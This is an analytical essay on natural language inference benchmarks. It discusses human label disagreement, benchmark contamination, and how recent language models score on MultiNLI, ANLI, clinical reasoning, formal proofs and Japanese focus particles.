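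The reasoning text almost completely determined which answer came first, but the division of the remaining probability depended largely on the model. The first finding is not very surprising, because the reasoning usually ends with a statement such as "Thus choose A", and any competent model that reads this will probably choose A. When the researchers cut off the last tenth of the text, the text's share of the differences in accuracy fell to 65% on MultiNLI and 44% on SNLI.

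The reported improvement in divergence is also hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues calculated probabilities by dividing the model's raw score for each option by the sum of the scores. With scores of 20, 18 and 16, this gives 37%, 33% and 30%, whereas softmax, the usual method, gives about 87%, 12% and 2%. Their method makes the model look uncertain on every pair, and uncertain predictions score well on pairs where people disagree about the label.

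A rough comparison with ChaosNLI's own figures suggests that this matters. Chen and colleagues appear to report values without the square root, although their formula includes it. If both papers used the same logarithm, a program that ignored the sentences and gave every label equal probability would score at least 0.09 on the MultiNLI pairs and 0.15 on the SNLI pairs. After reasoning, the seven models scored between 0.072 and 0.083 on the MultiNLI pairs and between 0.115 and 0.127 on the SNLI pairs. They were closer to people than that program, but not by much.

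The ranking results don't have this problem, since both methods put the labels in the same order. They are therefore the best evidence that reasoning determines which label a model rates highest but has little effect on how it rates the others.

### Should models predict the disagreement, or should tests remove it?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, and Nie and colleagues, conclude that researchers should test whether models can predict the full distribution of human judgements. Such predictions would be useful to a company that sells a cleaning product and wants to know if a quarter of its customers will conclude from the packaging label that the product is safe for children, even if most won't. A model that predicts only the majority's answer would not reveal that risk.

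Predicting how a hundred people will vote is a worse way to test whether a system understands a text. The person in the earlier table who is certain that the pair about tourist offices is neutral may understand both sentences perfectly, but has the highest divergence of the three. Predicting the votes also requires knowing about the people, including how often they make mistakes, and about their instructions. ChaosNLI's workers had to pick a single label even when they were unsure, and they knew that too many "inaccurate" answers could disqualify them. Some may have chosen the answer they expected others to give.

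The other conclusion is that researchers should define the task precisely enough for each pair to have one answer, as Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch wanted in 2005. The explanations in VariErr and LiveNLI give this view some support. If two people agree that the premise doesn't mention something and differ only on whether to call that neutral or a contradiction, a clear rule could resolve the disagreement. Rules about whether two sentences describe the same event would probably help too.

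But rules can't remove every disagreement, which is why Kalouli and colleagues proposed separate labels for logical and common-sense inference. Labeling instructions can't settle how forceful "swatting" is unless the researchers also decide what the word means. The test would then partly measure whether a system's answers match their opinion.

Chew and colleagues suggest choosing between the two approaches based on the source of the disagreement. Researchers should clarify the pairs and the instructions if certain pairs confuse everyone, and keep the distribution of labels if particular people consistently read things differently. This is sensible, though their analysis of VariErr shows that a dataset can have both problems at once.

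A better test of understanding might fix the rules where people disagree only about the labels, and for the remaining pairs accept any answer that an annotator still defends after reading the others' reasons. A system would no longer lose credit for a reasonable reading, but these pairs would be easy to guess. VariErr averages 1.5 defensible labels per pair, so random guessing among the three labels would be right half the time. The benchmark would therefore have to report accuracy on these pairs separately from accuracy on pairs with a single answer.

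## What do entailment tests show about current language models?

Most of the models in the experiments described so far are obsolete, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the systems people use now. Testing current models on SNLI, MultiNLI or ANLI would be easy, but few developers publish the results. In *Lost in Inference*, written in 2024 and published in 2025, Madaan and colleagues found only one release report for a major language model that included an NLI score. That was GPT-3's 2020 report, which gave a low score on part of ANLI.

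### Why the scores disappeared

Developers now emphasise abilities other than entailment. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) highlights programming, mathematics and difficult exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17.5%. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) includes similar tests along with logic puzzles. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis attribute the scarcity of NLI results to this shift towards broader tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

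NLI scores would probably also have made the new models look bad, so companies had little reason to include them when announcing an expensive model. A small, specialised model might have scored higher. By the end of 2019, fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5 had reached 86.7%, 90.2% and 92.2% on MultiNLI. GPT-3 had to learn the task from its prompt, and its developers concluded that NLI was difficult for general-purpose models.

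Small general-purpose models still score lower on MultiNLI than BERT did in 2018. Dikaios and colleagues tested five models that anyone can download and reported each one's accuracy with its best prompt. Gemma 2 9B scored 80.9%, Phi-4-Mini 80.7%, Mistral 7B 72.2%, Llama 3.1 8B 68.9% and Llama 3.2 3B 50.4%. The smaller version of BERT reached 84.6%, but only after fine-tuning. The five newer models were given at most 15 examples, so their lower scores don't show that they are worse at inference.

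### Six models on five old benchmarks

Madaan and colleagues examined whether the old benchmarks were still useful. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and three models from Mistral (Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B). All six were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The benchmarks were SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, the third round of ANLI, and αNLI (choosing between two explanations). Each prompt listed the possible answers by letter, and the researchers took the letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

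Without worked examples, the models did badly on everything except αNLI. A single example helped a lot, and adding more than three or four made little further difference. A model can hardly learn what English sentences mean from one example, so much of the initial poor performance probably came from using the labels incorrectly.

With enough examples, the best models reached 80–90% on some benchmarks. On ANLI, the larger models easily beat a fine-tuned BERT, but none passed 70%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, except on αNLI, where the Llama models levelled off at about 85%. The other four benchmarks could still separate stronger models from weaker ones.

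They also trained two Llama-style models from scratch on two trillion tokens of text and tested them during training. The 70-billion-parameter model began to improve on ANLI and αNLI after about 250 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model never got above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS, and its scores fluctuated so irregularly that they would be little use for comparing nearby stages of training.

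These scores are out of date. The six models are from 2023 and 2024, so 70% on ANLI does not show a limit on what language models can do.

### Had the models seen the answers?

All these datasets have been on the internet for years, so a model's training text may include the test pairs. Madaan and colleagues checked for this by looking for eight-token sequences that a test pair shared with the training text. They then compared a model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the pairs with little or no overlap. A model that had memorised answers should score higher on the whole benchmark than on those pairs.

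They found a lot of overlap for every benchmark except HANS, but almost no difference in scores. They suspect the overlap came mostly from the premises, many of which the datasets' makers had copied from public sources. Having read a photo caption before doesn't tell a model whether a hypothesis follows from it.

The check has limits, though. The researchers ran it only on the two models they had trained themselves, not on the six in the main comparison. The smaller of the two scored at chance on three of the benchmarks, so there were no high scores there that memorisation could explain. The method can also miss a copied hypothesis shorter than eight tokens, as many of SNLI's are. On ANLI, nearly every pair overlapped with the training text, which left too few clean pairs for a useful comparison. The result is good evidence that memorisation didn't inflate the 70-billion-parameter model's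 scores on MultiNLI and SNLI, but it doesn't extend to models trained later on other text. Outsiders usually can't repeat the check because developers rarely publish their training data.

### What the largest model got wrong

Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had apparently mislabelled, and judged that every one was open to some interpretation. They illustrate the problem with three pairs from ChaosNLI, the dataset with a hundred human labels per pair:

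| Premise | Hypothesis | The hundred people | Gold label | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit | Annexing Cuba is a great idea. | 31 neutral, 69 contradiction | contradiction | neutral |
| I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's. | I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best. | 66 entailment, 32 neutral, 2 contradiction | neutral | entailment |
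| Sorry but that's how it is. | This is how things are and there are no apologies about it. | 48 entailment, 12 neutral, 40 contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |

The model's answer to the second pair was marked wrong although two-thirds of the people chose it, and its answer to the third was marked correct although fewer than half of them did.

If the 40 errors were a random sample, it is unlikely that more than about 7% of the model's errors on MultiNLI were clear-cut. But the original annotators had already disagreed about the pairs in ChaosNLI, so if most of the 40 came from there, some were bound to be ambiguous. The researchers also didn't read a sample of the pairs the model got right, many of which might have looked ambiguous too.

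Replacing the gold labels with the hundred people's majority choice is a better test of whether the model was right all along. On the ChaosNLI pairs, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | MultiNLI pairs, original labels | MultiNLI pairs, majority of 100 | SNLI pairs, original labels | SNLI pairs, majority of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% |
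| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 53.2% | 49.5% | 48.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0% | 51.5% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 67.8% |

A model that always gave the majority's answer would have scored 68% on the original MultiNLI labels and 100% on the new ones. Llama 3.1 405B scored 64.0% on the original labels and 69.7% on the new ones, so doubtful gold labels explain some of its errors but not most. Many of the remaining errors were probably on pairs where the majority was slim, since the model's accuracy was often close to perfect where people agreed and fell as they became more divided. Its probabilities for the three labels also differed from the distribution of human answers much more than one group's answers differed from another's, though larger models came closer than smaller ones.

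### Results from 2025 and 2026

Few results on the old datasets have been published for the strongest models of the past two years. Recent NLI papers often test older models. For example, *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. ANLI's third round is still in use, for instance in *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026), which studies how to choose worked examples when prompt space is limited. HANS scores are especially hard to find. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3%, or 54.9% after the researchers amplified the parts of the network that handle certain long-distance links within a sentence. Guessing would score 50%, so Gemma 3 1B can't do the task, but it is tiny by current standards.

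The most useful recent evidence comes from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), which tested several models that companies run on their own servers, including one that reasons before answering. It removed words that a human reader would need, such as all the nouns. Every model's accuracy fell close to chance on ANLI, but the models still labelled many of the damaged MultiNLI pairs correctly.

The contrast between the two datasets need not come from newer models having memorised MultiNLI, because a RoBERTa model trained only on MultiNLI's training pairs showed the same contrast without ever having seen the test pairs. The researchers conclude that much of MultiNLI can be solved from surface clues even when the sentences are damaged. They also wrote new pairs without such clues, and every large language model labelled 93–98% of these correctly. So the models could draw ordinary inferences without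 these clues, although a high score on MultiNLI would not have shown this.

Claims about what language models lack often rest on tests of models much weaker than the best current ones. In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026) argue that models have gaps in their knowledge of how words relate to one another. They tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Phi-3 families, all small enough to run on one graphics card. They took relations between words from a database, such as that a dog is an animal, and sorted them into four groups. Each model gave a separate answer with each group added, and a decision tree combined the four answers. With this method, Llama 3.1's accuracy on SNLI rose from 63.1% to 74.7%.

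But the decision tree had been fitted to labelled pairs from the same dataset, so it could learn to correct for the way a model used the labels. On SICK, a simple majority vote among the four answers did no better, and sometimes worse, than the models had done without the added relations. If missing knowledge had been the main problem, supplying it should have helped here too. The ranking of the models also depended on the dataset. Phi-3 Medium beat Gemma 2 by 87.4% to 73.6% on SNLI but lost by 74.0% to 85.5% on SICK. Different labelling conventions, or earlier exposure to one of the datasets, would explain this better than a gap in vocabulary, since both datasets describe everyday scenes in simple words.

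Lappin's June 2026 review, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concludes that models remain far from human performance on inference that requires general knowledge. Its section on NLI relies on 2019 and 2021 studies of BERT and a 2024 experiment with sentence pairs from computer science papers. In that experiment, Llama 2 was the better of two prompted language models, with an F1 score of 51.8. A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 77.2, non-experts 79.8 and experts 89.3.

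Llama 2 came out three years before the review, so its score doesn't show what models could do in 2026. RoBERTa lost only about two points when tested on a different branch of computer science, which gives little support to Lappin's claim that performance declines quickly outside the training domain. One of the BERT studies found that the model could still label pairs after researchers corrupted the sentences. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* revisits that kind of experiment and finds that it measures the benchmark as much as the model. The review covers newer systems when discussing storytelling and medical images, but it gives no evidence of how they perform on NLI.

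### Clinical trials: knowledge without inference?

Several narrower tests include stronger models. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) tried to separate missing knowledge from faulty inference. They wrote templates for four kinds of clinical reasoning, made ten NLI items from each, and added true-or-false statements to check whether a model knew the medical facts behind each item.

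In one item, a patient with severe kidney disease is taking 1,000 mg of the diabetes drug metformin twice a day. The hypothesis is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The intended label is contradiction, because metformin is dangerous for someone with such poor kidney function. The matching true statement is that this dose is unsuitable for her, and it includes the reason.

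The table shows how often each model was right when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. The last column averages the results on the true-or-false statements:

| Model | Does the treatment cause the effect? | Do drug, dose and patient fit together? | Does the evidence support the diagnosis? | How serious is the risk? | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 1% | 29% | 11% | 98% |
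| o3 | 72% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 0% | 8% | 1% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 19% | 31% | 13% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29% | 10% | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 2% | 29% | 5% | 99% |

The paper reports that the models averaged 91.8% on knowledge and 25% on inference across both prompting methods, although its detailed inference results average 21%. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant facts but can't combine them.

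The knowledge scores rule out simple ignorance for most of the models, but the inference scores are hard to trust. Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest score on medical knowledge but the highest on risk, where o3 got nothing right. This is a strange ranking for a test of reasoning. Several scores are also far below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models consistently used the labels differently from the researchers.

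The labels are questionable. In one item, the premise is that 40% of wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with a cream, and the hypothesis is that the cream speeds up healing. There were no untreated patients for comparison, so the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. The correct label is "neutral" according to both the paper's discussion and its formal definition of the labels, but the template for these items gives "contradiction". If the researchers scored answers by the template, a model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

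The metformin item has a similar problem. The drug could lower the patient's blood sugar and still endanger her, so "neutral" is a defensible answer. In another item, the most common side effect is pain at the injection site, and a few patients have heart attacks. The hypothesis that the pain carried "the highest patient risk" is meant to be false because heart attacks are worse, but in medical statistics "risk" often means only how frequently something happens.

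Jullien and colleagues argue that noisy labels can't explain the results because the models repeated the same answer in 87% of attempts on average. This doesn't follow, because a careful reader would also disagree with a wrong label every time.

Some of the errors are real failures of inference. In one premise, a woman has a fever, pain in her side, painful urination and *E. coli* in her urine, but her doctor suggests a pulled muscle. One answer described the evidence as pointing to a urinary tract infection, then labelled that hypothesis a contradiction because the doctor disagreed. Neither missing knowledge nor a doubtful label explains this error, since the models generally answered "true" when asked whether it was true or false that these findings confirm an infection. With only ten items per task and many disputable labels, the experiment can't show how common such failures are.

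### Proofs that a program can check

Tests can avoid disputed labels by using formal logic and having a program check every step. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) took this approach with 24 models. Its benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks, including writing proofs, checking them and filling in missing steps. The problems use abstract symbols, so factual knowledge doesn't help.

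On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. The three models scored within four points of one another on MATH 500, a popular set of mathematics problems marked only on the final answer. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and the smaller o4-mini scored 6%. Newer models may do much better, and the paper describes rapid progress.

In ProofGrid, models often wrote proofs containing a bad step that they rejected when asked about that step alone. They could recognise the rule but didn't always follow it in a longer argument. This is much better evidence of faulty inference than the clinical test provides, because the prompt contains the knowledge needed and the correct answer isn't a matter of opinion. But ProofGrid leaves out nearly everything that makes ordinary NLI difficult, such as vague words, pronouns and unstated assumptions.

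Combining natural language with formal logic brings back some of the label problems. FOLIO is a dataset of English premises and conclusions with matching logical formulas. According to *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), 18% of the labels FOLIO's creators chose differed from those a logic program derived from the formulas. The main cause was errors in the formulas, not in the labels. About 2% involved unstated background knowledge, and it was unclear whether a reader could assume it.

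### "Taro also came"

*Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (Mikami and Yanaka, 2026) tests language models in detail on a small part of ordinary language, Japanese particles that attach to a word and contrast it with alternatives. For example, *Taro-mo kita* means "Taro also came". The speaker takes for granted that someone other than Taro came, which linguists call a presupposition. The presupposition remains when the sentence is made less certain. "Taro might have come too" still implies that somebody else came, although it leaves open whether Taro did.

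Their dataset, FoNLI, has 5,737 problems. The researchers started from a collection that experts had written by hand, then added new types of problem and thousands of variants with different nouns and verbs. Three native speakers without training in linguistics labelled two sampled variants of each problem type. The researchers kept a type when the majority agreed with the intended label for both variants, and inspected or dropped the others.

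OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest overall accuracy, 85.1%. It scored only 41.5% on the 1,057 problems that depended on a presupposition, so it got about 95% of the others right. The best Japanese-specialised model, LLM-jp-4-8B-Instruct, scored 82.9% overall and 34.0% on presuppositions. All the models gave fairly stable answers when only the nouns and verbs changed, so unfamiliar words weren't the main difficulty.

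The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-5.2 on the presupposition problems, scoring 53.6%, mainly because it answered "yes" to most questions. A higher score can therefore come from a cruder method, even on a narrow test with checked labels.

Mikami and Yanaka read the reasoning that another Japanese model, LLM-jp-4-8B-Thinking, produced before answering. It often missed what a sentence presupposed, and sometimes treated "might" as cancelling the presupposition. For that model, the problem seems to be incomplete knowledge of what the particles mean in context. GPT-5.2 may have the same weakness, or it may have identified the presuppositions but not classed them as entailments, because linguists distinguish the two.

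Adding a worked example with the same structure as the test question raised GPT-5.2's overall score to 89.9%. It also raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter version of Swallow, a Llama model with extra Japanese training, from 70.3% to 97.6%. But the example always had the same answer as the question, so a model could have copied it, and the gains don't show that the models only needed to learn the convention. When the prompt instead contained one example of each label, GPT-5.2 scored 84.9%, no better than with no examples.

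Another group of problems involved sentences that look alike but mean different things. *Taro-shika konakatta* means "Only Taro came", although it contains a negative verb and differs by one particle from *Taro-wa konakatta*, "Taro did not come". The larger models mostly handled this contrast, but some smaller ones didn't. All of them had trouble with subtler pairs. For example, wanting to go to "places such as America and Canada" doesn't strictly entail wanting to go to America and Canada, but many people would accept that inference in conversation.

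### Scores and errors on public tests

Above about 95% on MultiNLI, further gains are as likely to be a bad sign as a good one. The hundred people's majority choice conflicts with about 5.1% of the gold labels in the development set. A model that scored 98% would have to match at least 3.1 of those 5.1 percentage points, or about three in five of the conflicting labels. It might share a minority reading now and then, but to do so that often, it would probably need to have memorised the answers or learned the annotators' habits.

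Doubtful labels also affect when a benchmark is exhausted. Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider a benchmark obsolete when most models pass 90%, but not when only the best two or three reach about 95%, because it can still separate strong models from weak ones. On MultiNLI, a difference between 93% and 96% might reflect better inference or better agreement with doubtful labels, so the benchmark stops being useful at a lower score than it would with reliable labels. Developers could learn more from new pairs that they keep private and have several people label.

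Low scores also need checking, because they can depend on the prompt. Phi-4-Mini gave the same label to nearly every MultiNLI pair when Dikaios and colleagues' prompts had five or fewer examples. With 15 examples, it matched Gemma 2, though its grasp of English can't have changed between the two prompts. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), a study of negation, Phi-4-Mini handled the task reliably with no examples, while versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave one label to almost everything. Before concluding that a model can't do an inference, researchers should at least try several prompts and check how often the model uses each label.

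An individual error is most informative when nearly everyone agrees on the answer and the model has demonstrably learned the relevant facts. The pair about the patient with the urinary infection meets both conditions reasonably well, but the pair about annexing Cuba fails the first because 31 of the hundred people gave the same "wrong" answer as Llama.
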